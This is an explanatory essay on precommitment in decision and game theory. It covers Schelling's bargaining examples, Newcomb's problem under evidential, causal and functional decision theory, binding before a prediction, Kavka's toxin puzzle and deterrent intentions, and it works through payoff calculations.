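# Precommitment in Newcomb's problem and in games of predation, and how it differs from belief

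## What it means to bind oneself, and what it means to believe

Precommitment is a step an agent takes now to fix a later action, or to make the penalty for departing from it too great, whatever the agent wants when the time comes. Two fields study it. Decision theory deals with how a single agent should choose under uncertainty, and game theory deals with agents whose results depend on one another's choices. In both, an agent can sometimes do better by settling an action in advance, even though another action would bring a better result once the moment arrives.

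Precommitment is easy to confuse with conviction because the two can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose Anna and Ben both leave a party at eleven. Anna knew she would want to stay, so that afternoon she gave a friend $300, which the friend keeps if Anna is still there at five past eleven. Ben has an exam in the morning and thinks an early night is best. The difference would show only if the party improved at half past ten. Anna would then want to stay, but she would leave to avoid losing the $300. If Ben decided that the party was worth a tired morning, he would be free to stay.

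Carl also leaves at eleven, because he believes that the last bus goes then and that he would be stranded if he stayed. This is a counterfactual belief, meaning a belief about what would happen if someone acted differently. Carl's is false, since the buses run all night. He doesn't know that he is free to stay, and checking the timetable would remove his reason to leave. Anna also has a counterfactual belief, that staying would cost her $300, but hers is true because she made it true.

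Ben has only an intention, a settled plan that he can still abandon. Anna had the same intention in the afternoon and added a forfeit to it.

### Ropes, forfeits and promises

The standard example of binding oneself is Ulysses in the *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to shipwreck. On Circe's advice, he has his crew tie him to the mast, stop their own ears with wax and row on. When the song begins he longs to go to the Sirens, but the ropes hold him. He has to be tied up before the song starts, but the Sirens don't need to know about it, because the ropes only have to restrain Ulysses himself later. The economist Robert Strotz used the story as the epigraph to a 1956 article on people whose preferences change over time, and who may therefore want to restrict what their later selves can do.

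In the same year Thomas Schelling, also an economist, described how binding oneself can influence other people. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so he has little reason to believe a plain refusal to go higher. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this. The buyer wanted the seller to believe that he would not go above $16,000, and he achieved this without deception by making the belief true.

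Unlike Ulysses, who expects his wishes to change, the buyer will still prefer paying $19,000 to losing the house, and the seller can count on that. The bet therefore helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it. A secret bet would limit the buyer's options without improving his bargaining position. Schelling also saw that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so the bet binds the buyer less if the third party is easy to reach or tempt.

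The idea became best known through Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In its second chapter, he claims that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that the idea had come to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding work of game theory, not the book itself.

The buyer makes his bet with an outsider so that the seller cannot release him from it, whereas a promise is made to the person one is dealing with, who may waive it. A promise needs something to back it, such as a court, a reputation, or future dealings that a breach would spoil. Without such backing, the speaker has only stated an intention and is as free as before. Schelling remarks that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and it is a privilege because nobody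 would lend to a company without it. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep quiet, but neither can find a way to make the oath hold.

Schelling also distinguished commitment from belief. Someone who wants to deter a rival with a threat that would hurt them both can bind himself to carry it out. He can also pretend to believe, wrongly, that carrying it out would hurt him little. If the rival believes the pretence, it has the same effect on him as a real commitment, but the person making the threat is not bound.

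### Newcomb's problem

In these cases somebody can see the rope or the contract. In Newcomb's problem, the onlooker is replaced by a predictor, which forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969 and returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008).

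An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take only that box. The agent knows all this. Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, specify that its forecasts are correct 99% of the time, which allows exact calculations.

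| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the lower row is better by $1,000. Taking both boxes is the dominant action because it does better than the alternative in every state of the world, and the states do not causally depend on the choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses an example that shows why the clause about causal dependence matters. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. The argument fails because studying affects whether he passes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice does not affect the prediction, because the predictor has already made it.

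The choice is nonetheless strong evidence about what the predictor did. Nozick considered, then gave up, the view that such evidence is enough to block a dominance argument. Gardner printed his explanation in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. In Nozick's example, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player whoever his father was, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since no career can change who one's father was. He concluded that an act's influence on the states counts against dominance, but a mere correlation does not. He also conceded that a parallel case cannot settle a hard one unless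 somebody explains why the hard one looks harder.

### Two ways to value an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) turn this disagreement into arithmetic. Both value an act by a weighted average of how good its possible outcomes are, and they differ in the weights. For an act A and states S, with u for the value of an outcome, EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act:

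EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

CDT uses the probability of a counterfactual conditional, "if A were done, S would hold", written A □→ S:

EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A and S)

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed the second formula in a 1972 letter. On his account, such a conditional is true when S holds in the nearest possible world in which the agent does A. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. They described the first quantity as the news value of an act and the second as its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants.

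With a 99% predictor, and money standing in for value, the EDT figures are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing can have the higher evidential value even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If p is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing has the higher value when 1,000,000p is greater than 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 0.5005. Many readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the puzzle found the same threshold, and Nozick pointed out that this calculation assumes each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.

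Let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Under CDT, her choice does not alter q, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. If she thinks the chances are even, she compares $500,000 with $501,000. If she has noticed that she leans towards taking both boxes, and so puts q at 1%, she compares $10,000 with $11,000.

Nozick insisted that two-boxers, who accept the dominance argument, expect to leave with $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is the right choice. They are not trying to outwit the predictor. When told that one-boxers end up with the money, they answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Opinion has stayed divided. Of the first 148 letters to the magazine, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In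 the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

The party guests now face the two boxes, and each takes only the opaque one. Anna has signed a contract that costs her $5,000 if she takes both, so two-boxing would leave her $4,000 worse off than one-boxing, whether or not the opaque box holds the million. Ben follows EDT and thinks one-boxing is the best act. Carl believes that touching the other box would make the million drop through a trapdoor in the opaque one. He is wrong, but given his belief, he can follow CDT strictly and still take one box. Only Anna has bound herself, and whether her contract also earns her the million depends on whether she signed it early enough for the predictor to take it into account.

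Some writers use the word "precommitment" more widely. *Pre-Commitment*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes "formal" precommitment, such as paying a deposit, from "effective" precommitment, the idea that in a deterministic universe an agent is committed to whatever it will do. The wider sense is partly apt because predictors respond to what an agent will do, whether or not a contract binds it. But it makes everyone equally precommitted, including Anna, Ben and Carl. It is clearer to call Ben predictable and keep "bound" for Anna.

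Intending to take one box is a poor substitute for binding oneself to take it. Several of Nozick's correspondents planned to decide sincerely on one box while the predictor was still watching, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor. A good predictor would foresee the change of mind too.

### Choosing a policy

EDT and CDT evaluate single acts, whereas updateless decision theories evaluate policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation the agent might face. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follows it even when an observation makes another act look better. MacDermott and colleagues formally define updatelessness as not conditioning on observations when calculating expected value. The best-known related theory is functional decision theory (FDT). In Yudkowsky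 and Soares's version (*Functional Decision Theory*, 2017), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and looks for the output that would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, both the forecast and the choice depend on that function, so a rule of one-boxing is worth $990,000 and a rule of two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same figures for a different reason. An EDT agent treats its act as evidence of what the box contains, while an FDT agent takes the forecast to follow from its rule. The FDT agent has not bound itself in Anna's sense, since it could take both boxes without paying a forfeit, and it does not imagine a trapdoor. A follower of CDT will object that the money is already either there or not, and will see no reason to keep to a policy merely because it was the best one to have.

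### The same structure in games of predation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newcomb's problem requires an inferior act that is correlated with a good state but does not cause it. No superhuman forecaster is needed, and games between ordinary players can have this feature. Predation games, in which a player can profit by raiding, driving out or destroying another, are one such family.

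Suppose a kingdom with a strong fleet lies across the water from a small port. In spring, the port's merchants decide how much to stock based on whether they expect the kingdom to raid in autumn. If they fill their warehouses, the kingdom gets 60 from peaceful trade or 80 from a raid. If they leave them nearly empty, it gets 10 from trade or 20 from a raid. By autumn the stocks are fixed, and raiding brings in more either way. Yet the kingdom gets 20 if it raids and the merchants foresaw it, and 60 if it holds off and they rightly trusted it to.

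This game has the same payoff structure as Newcomb's problem, with different numbers. Once both sides know each other's strength, and the weaker cannot seriously harm an attacker, attacking is often the dominant action for the stronger, just as taking the second box is. Good harbour defences, or allies who would retaliate, could change this by making the fleet lose more than the raid brings in. The merchants differ from Newcomb's predictor because they have their own goods at stake and may forecast badly. If they ignore the kingdom's likely conduct altogether, the kingdom gains nothing from restraint. When strong and weak civilisations meet, they may not even know beforehand which will turn out to be the stronger.

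A king may refrain from raiding because he scrapped his warships in the spring, because he thinks peace is the better course, or because he believes that a sea god drowns raiders. Merchants would do well to find out the reason before they fill their warehouses, because by autumn the king can change his mind about peace or lose his faith in the god, but he cannot sail ships he has scrapped.

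## Newcomb's problem with a chance to commit before the prediction

Nozick's agent first hears of the boxes when they are already in front of her. Suppose instead that she hears of them a week ahead. On Monday, a notary offers her a contract that binds her to taking only the opaque box. On Wednesday, the predictor studies her, predicts her choice, and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. On Friday, she chooses. Signing the contract on Monday can influence the prediction, but signing it on Thursday cannot, because the prediction has already been made.

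### What the bond is worth

Dora follows CDT, so without a bond she will take both boxes on Friday. The predictor is right 99% of the time and will take account of anything she signs on Monday. If she values each dollar as much as the last, then on Monday CDT values being bound to one box at $990,000 and staying free at $11,000. EDT gives the same values for taking one box and taking both.

The bond is therefore worth $979,000 by Dora's own reckoning, and she would pay the notary up to that amount. She would probably have to borrow the money, and one time in a hundred she would end the week with the debt and an empty box.

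On Thursday the same bond can no longer affect what is in the box. It would only make her leave the $1,000 behind, so she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid being bound by it.

One formula covers both days. Let a be the probability that the predictor expects one box if she signs, and b the probability that it expects one box if she doesn't. Then:

Value of the bond = $1,000,000 × (a − b) − $1,000

On Monday a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, while on Thursday they are equal. The bond pays for itself if it raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Signing early doesn't help if the predictor never learns of the bond. A Monday bond is then worth no more than a Thursday one, just as a secret bet would not have helped Schelling's house buyer. Even a predictor that is usually right might base its forecasts on people's age and education, without checking what they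 have signed.

### Why CDT gives two answers

Dora evaluates a different act on each day, which is why CDT can seem to recommend one box on Monday and two on Friday. Signing on Monday affects the forecast, but picking up a box on Friday doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this by adding a second offer, based on the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, a lesion gives people a taste for smoking and also tends to give them cancer, but smoking does no harm. Suppose a follower of CDT can commit to taking one box before the prediction is made, and can also commit to never smoking before any cancer has spread. She accepts the first offer and refuses the second, since giving up smoking would not improve her chances of survival. They cite the philosopher Simon Burgess, who in 2004 divided Newcomb's problem into two stages. In the first, the predictor is still gathering information, so the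 agent can influence the prediction and should commit to one box. In the second, she should take both boxes if she still can.

Ulysses needed ropes because he expected his wishes to change. Dora's wish to get as much money as possible stays the same all week, but by Friday she can influence less.

A harder case, called Newcomb Insurance, comes from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog discusses it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

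| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a right forecast | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on a wrong forecast | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on a right forecast | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on a wrong forecast | $175 | −$25 |

The fourth row beats the first in both columns, and the second beats the third, so if she were choosing a whole row, she would never bet that the forecast is right. Yet when the time comes to bet, she trusts the predictor and makes that bet. She learns nothing between the two choices, and what she wants doesn't change.

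The post defends CDT by arguing that she never controls both choices at once. When she chooses boxes, she has to treat her later bet as if it were someone else's act. Similarly, two people who fail to cooperate may both see that they would have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone. This defence shows that CDT does not contradict itself, but its followers can still foresee that they will choose a combination of acts that does worse in every state than another combination. They would therefore benefit here too from a notary who could bind them to a whole combination.

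### Rewriting oneself

Instead of signing a contract, Dora might change the way she makes decisions. If she uses CDT on Monday to choose her new rule, she will pick the one with the best effects from Monday onwards. That rule is to take one box when the forecast rests on a study of her made after the change, and both boxes when it rests on an earlier one. If the predictor scanned her on Sunday, she is too late to influence the forecast, even if the predictor did its calculations on Wednesday.

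*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) considers the extreme case, in which the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. Even a follower of CDT who can bind herself whenever she likes will then take both boxes, and will probably leave with $1,000. A follower of FDT still takes one box, because it doesn't matter to him whether he adopted his rule before or after the forecast. Dora's rewriting doesn't make her a follower of FDT, because she still takes both boxes whenever the predictor got its information before Monday.

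Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds a causal model in which an agent's decision theory can affect the forecast but her act cannot. He asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, perhaps through education, if everyone is going to face the boxes. Let Δ be the amount by which following CDT rather than EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two boxes. With x for the small sum and z for the large one, CDT brings in more money only if

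Δ < x/z

With Nozick's amounts, x/z is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, which is also where Dora's bond broke even. The figures match because teaching people a theory before the prediction has the same effect as binding them. Sjölander assumes that agents' beliefs are accurate and that the predictor treats two theories alike if they recommend the same act. Dora could accept this result and still take both boxes on Friday, because she is no longer choosing which theory people should have been taught.

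### Four people and four pieces of news

We can now compare Dora with three people who take only the opaque box. Anna agrees with Dora that taking both boxes is the dominant action, but she signed her $5,000 contract on Monday. Carl still believes in the trapdoor, so he thinks leaving the $1,000 alone will get him the million. Emil chooses by policy, as FDT recommends. They hear each of the following pieces of news separately, just before they choose.

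| News | Anna | Carl | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast came before you had heard of the problem | One box | One box | Both | One box |
| You can buy release from any bond for $500 | Pays, takes both | One box | Both | One box |
| The opaque box is open, and the million is there | One box | One box | Both | One box |
| Your choice cannot affect what is in the boxes | One box | Both | Both | One box |

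If the forecast came before Anna had heard of the problem, it also came before she signed, so her bond has earned her nothing. She will regret signing, but she still won't give up $5,000 to gain $1,000. Carl's trapdoor would work on Friday no matter when the predictor made its forecast. Emil thinks the forecast depends on the rule he follows, and a good predictor could have worked out his rule before anyone told him about the boxes.

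The offer of release changes only Anna's choice. She pays $500, collects the extra $1,000, and is $500 better off whether or not the million is there. The predictor must not have foreseen the offer either, or it would have expected her to accept, and the bond would not have earned her the million. Carl has no bond, and he would refuse the second box even if someone paid him $500 to take it. Emil has been free to take both boxes all along. If he did hold a bond, he would want to know whether the predictor had taken account of what he does when released, and would buy his release only if it hadn't.

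Seeing the million would not change what any of the four choose, unless Carl can also see that the box has a solid floor. If the box were empty, Anna and Carl would choose differently. Anna would leave with nothing, since taking the $1,000 would cost her $5,000. Carl would take the $1,000 because he would have no million to lose. The part of Emil's theory that people find hardest to accept is that he would leave $1,000 beside a million he can see.

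The last piece of news matters only to Carl, because the others already believed it. Emil would change his mind and take both boxes if he learned that the predictor had based the forecast on his shoe size, since the forecast would then have nothing to do with his rule.

Ben, who follows EDT, also takes one box, though he doesn't think his choice puts anything in it. Telling him that it can't affect the contents doesn't change his decision. If he sees the contents, however, he takes both boxes, because his choice no longer gives him evidence about them. Neither Ben nor Emil would pay the notary on Monday, since they expect to take one box anyway.

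Perhaps few people who favour one box reason like Ben. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also held with two transparent boxes, where EDT recommends taking both. They argued that committing to one box would make the million likely. That is a good reason to sign on Monday, but it gives somebody who never signed no reason to take one box on Friday.

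*Two-boxing is irrational* defends taking one box without any causal belief. The one-boxer can simply say that she aims to get a million. Once a two-boxer has made up her mind, she expects to get $1,000, and the only aim she can give is to get more than she would by taking one box. According to the paper, such an aim justifies an act only if it leads to an aim that one can state without the "would". For example, if a businessman wants to do better than his rival would have done, and thinks the rival would have made a million, he acquires the plain aim of making more than a million. The two-boxer has no such plain aim that favours taking both boxes. Dora can reject the principle, since she judges every choice by comparing the act with what would happen otherwise. The argument is more successful in showing that one-boxers don't need a trapdoor than in showing that two-boxing is irrational.

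### Does a bound person decide anything?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, study binding through a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and he offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking the next one gives her a little more apple and never changes whether her total is finite or infinite. If her choices don't influence one another, she takes every piece and has to leave.

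Eve can avoid this if she can bind herself at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. After that, Arntzenius and his co-authors write, she "will have no future decisions". Only planning to stop at a million doesn't help, because when she gets there she will have just as good a reason to take one more. They follow CDT, and they conclude that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself, not from a defect in her rationality.

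Schwarz likewise says that in Newcomb's problem, a person who binds herself to taking one box turns her later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. In his view, nobody can rationally decide to take one box, but a rational person might end up taking one because she bound herself earlier.

Whether this is right depends on what binding is, and Meacham distinguishes two conceptions of it. On the first, a person has an extra option that takes her straight to the result of a plan, with no choices in between. On the second, she has enough willpower to carry out whatever she has planned. He argues that Arntzenius and his co-authors need the extra option, because willpower can't help someone who always chooses as CDT recommends. If she carried out a plan that required a different choice, she would no longer be choosing as CDT recommends.

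Anna can still take both boxes on Friday after signing the contract. She decides not to because the contract makes that $4,000 worse for her than taking one, and CDT recommends the same choice. If the notary had locked the second box away, she would have had nothing to decide. If she had only made a firm resolution on Monday, nothing would force her to keep it, and keeping it would cost her $1,000 according to CDT. CDT therefore gives her no reason here for resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan because it was the best plan, without being forced to.

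Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that a problem in which the agent can bind herself is different from one in which she can't. If nobody offered Dora the chance to sign on Monday, the fact that she would gladly have done so doesn't settle what she should do on Friday.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box tend to leave with far more money, and Gibbard and Harper imagined them asking two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart. David Lewis, who also defended taking both boxes, titled a 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" Two-boxers usually answer, as Gibbard and Harper did, that the problem rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this answer consistent but unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that taking one box is irrational.

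The reply is also easy to overstate. As Greene points out, the predictor pays people for being likely to take one box, whether or not they are irrational. Anna, for example, shares all of Dora's opinions about rational choice, but she gets the million because she signed a contract.

Another answer to the taunt is a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer. Meacham takes one from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she is going to win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction, since it has no effect on the game, and backs the Yankees every time. She can expect nine wins and one loss, a gain of $7. A follower of EDT backs the Red Sox every time, because she would rather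 win $2 than $1 if she is told she will win, and lose $1 than $2 if she is told she will lose. She can expect to lose $7.

She could avoid the loss by binding herself to the Yankees before the predictor speaks. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne suggest that losses don't count against a theory if they befall only people who can't bind themselves. This principle was meant to protect CDT, but it excuses only EDT. CDT's followers still lose, even if they can bind themselves, when the predictor made its forecast before they were born. Meacham rejects the principle, and without it each theory has cases in which its followers do worse.

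Greene traces the disagreement to what each side is testing. One side compares acts while holding the prediction fixed, and finds that taking both boxes always brings in $1,000 more. The other compares decision theories, letting the prediction vary with the theory, and finds that people whose theory recommends one box usually get the million. Both results are correct, but Greene thinks only the test of theories shows what is rational. Dora can admit that she would have made more money as a one-boxer. To conclude that she should take one box on Friday, she would also have to accept that an act is rational whenever the most profitable theory to hold recommends it, and she denies this.

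### Binding oneself before hearing of the problem

Most people who face Newcomb's problem have no warning and no formal way to commit beforehand. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2011 that causal decision theorists should take one box even so. Schwarz counts him among those who think we should bind ourselves in advance by becoming people who would take one box in any Newcomb problem, in case we ever face one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, attributes a stronger claim to Spohn, that the decision is in place before the prediction even if the person has never considered the question, because thinking about it only brings out a view she already held. Neal objects that people sometimes reconsider a view and change it. On both accounts of Spohn's proposal, the effective decision comes early enough to influence the prediction, which is why the proposal could appeal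 to a causal decision theorist.

Schwarz doubts that becoming a one-boxer would leave an agent better off. In his Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same as before, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original problem. It leaves the opaque box empty if it thinks she would take one box in that problem, and puts in $1,000,000 if it thinks she would take both. Everybody should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and a follower of FDT would do so. But if the demon has judged them correctly, those who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000.

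With a 99% accurate demon, a disposition to one-box earns $979,000 in the original problem but costs $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. So whether the disposition is worth having depends almost entirely on which case a person is more likely to meet. Schwarz thinks both cases are equally far-fetched and that nobody can say which is more likely.

A reader of his blog replied that life has many situations like Newcomb's problem and very few vengeful demons. People often decide whether to trust one another with something valuable, and they favour those who seem unlikely to take advantage. This is plausible, but another reader pointed out that people also care about honesty and their own reputation. Someone who would feel ashamed to cheat a friend may prefer not to, in which case she gives up nothing by being trustworthy and the situation isn't a Newcomb problem. These examples support a one-boxing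 disposition only where cheating would still be the better act for the person who has been trusted.

Defenders of FDT might call Newcomb's Revenge unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes people for how they reach decisions, but fair if it rewards them for a prediction of what they will do. The demon looks only at what people would do, but in a problem they aren't currently facing. So unlike Nozick's agent, they can't improve their prospects by being the kind of person who acts differently in the case at hand. Schwarz sees no important difference between the two cases. Even if he is right, his example doesn't affect Dora's decision on Monday, as long as her contract covers one known pair of boxes and no demon is watching.

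### Predictors that could exist

Neal argues that whether to take one box or both depends on how the predictor makes its predictions. EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor is slightly better than a coin flip, so he describes predictors that somebody could actually build. Participants spend a short time in an examination room, where the predictor may measure their height and head size and look up their age or grades. It then fills the boxes, and the participants go to another room with pencil and paper and as much time as they like to decide. The predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, and Neal thinks it is clear that these participants should take both boxes.

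Participants should be given time to think only after the predictor has filled the boxes. If they deliberate while it is still examining them, their thinking might affect the forecast, and CDT and EDT might no longer disagree. Neal's two rooms therefore separate Burgess's two stages. A bond would be worth buying before the examination only if the predictor would notice the bond or something the bond changed. A predictor that looked only at height, head size and old grades would fill the boxes the same way with or without the bond, so the notary's offer would be worth minus $1,000 on Monday too.

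According to Neal, a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating each participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If such a simulation would be conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, then a person facing the boxes can't tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box, because if she is the simulation, doing so causes the predictor to fill it. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares what the real participant receives, taking one box has an even chance of gaining the participant a million dollars and an even chance of costing the participant $1,000.

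Dora would take one box from this predictor without having seen the notary, because she believes that her choice might put the million in the box. Carl believes something similar, but only Dora's belief could be true.

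## The toxin puzzle and deterrent threats: can one simply intend?

Newcomb's predictor pays people for what it expects them to do. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a billionaire who pays for an intention alone. The intention is to drink a vial of toxin that would make a person painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Suppose the billionaire makes his offer to Dora, who follows CDT. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will check her intention. Any payment will reach her account by ten in the morning, and after that she is free not to drink the toxin.

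Dora would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. Her first idea is to intend to drink, collect the money and then change her mind. But if she plans at midnight to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. At most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend to drink.

So she considers really drinking the toxin. By the afternoon, though, the billionaire will have paid or not, and drinking will only make her ill for a day. She knows tonight that she will have no reason to drink, and that she acts on her reasons. She therefore expects not to drink, and the scanner detects no intention to drink. Gritting her teeth and repeating "I will drink that toxin" doesn't change this.

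Kavka's explanation is that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than an order one gives oneself. The million dollars gives Dora an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

Ben, who follows EDT, does no better. By the afternoon he will know whether the money has arrived, so drinking can't give him any further evidence about it. Emil, who chooses by policy, has no difficulty. If he would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, a rule of drinking is worth $990,000 to him, compared with nothing for a rule of not drinking. He knows that he will follow the first rule and drink, so the scanner detects the intention.

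### Wanting, expecting and being bound

In Kavka's story, a son who works as a strategist suggests binding oneself. Dora could promise someone who would never release her that she will drink the toxin, sign away all her money to a political party she hates if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to enforce the plan. Any of these would give her a reason to drink, and then she could intend to. She would have to make the arrangement before midnight, but the billionaire wouldn't need to hear of it, because the scanner would detect its effect on her mind. However, the contract forbids all such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

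A false belief could also enable Carl to intend to drink. If he thought that the billionaire took the money back from people who didn't drink, he would have a reason to drink and could intend to. Kavka's agent tries to acquire such a belief, hoping to learn that earlier recipients won the million only when they drank, but her nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has had the offer before.

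A person can be bound to swallow the toxin without intending to swallow it. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, imagines a person strapped to a couch overnight with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. She can be certain she will swallow it and yet intend nothing. Gauthier therefore adds that the person offering the money would have to accept the straps as evidence of an intention, not as a way to avoid having one.

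Everyone in the table below wants to have the intention to drink the toxin at midnight. The forfeit and the straps would break Kavka's contract, but they show how someone can have one of the other attitudes without another.

| | Expects to swallow the toxin | Is bound to | Intends to drink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | No | No | No |
| Anna, who has signed a large forfeit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carl, who thinks drinking secures the money | Yes | No | Yes |
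| Emil, who keeps to the best policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone strapped to the couch | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

### Does intending to act include believing that one will?

In the table, everybody who intends to drink also expects to. Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. Gilbert Harman and David Velleman hold that it does. Velleman goes further and treats an intention as a kind of belief that helps to make itself true.

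Michael Bratman disagrees. In one of his examples, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows he tends to ride home without thinking once he is on his bicycle. He isn't confident he will stop, yet it seems natural to say that he intends to. Bratman requires only that a person's intentions be consistent with her beliefs. The cyclist couldn't rationally intend to stop if he were sure he would ride past.

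Dora fails to meet even this weaker requirement, since she expects not to drink. The dispute would matter more for someone who thought she had an even chance of being stubborn enough to drink. Harman would say she doesn't yet intend to, while Bratman could allow that she might intend to, although she would still need a reason to drink.

If intending does include believing, part of Dora's difficulty is that people can't adopt a belief for the sake of a reward. Suppose the billionaire paid her for believing that she will drink. The money would make the belief worth having, but it wouldn't be evidence that the belief is true. As Gauthier points out, believing something means taking it to be true, so she can't simply decide to believe what her evidence doesn't support. She could try an indirect method, as Pascal advised unbelievers to do by acting as if they had faith until it came. But she has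 only until midnight, and the contract rules out the quicker methods.

Beliefs about one's own future acts can bring about what they predict. Someone who is convinced that she will finish a race may finish it because of that conviction. On Velleman's view, this lets people form such beliefs before they have evidence for them. But it works only if holding the belief would lead to the act. Dora expects that even if she somehow went to bed convinced that she would drink, she would see the next day that she had nothing to gain and put the vial down. Kavka himself compares intention to belief, saying that reasons for action limit what we can intend much as evidence limits what we can believe.

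### Intending to retaliate

Kavka (1978) had already found this pattern in nuclear deterrence. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Bluffing is risky because the enemy would probably learn of it from leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation recognises that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

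Kavka argues that the nation is right to form the intention to retaliate, even though acting on it would be wrong. An intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to, but this one also affects what the enemy does. If it deters the enemy, the nation never has occasion to retaliate. So the nation's leader can strongly want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate at all.

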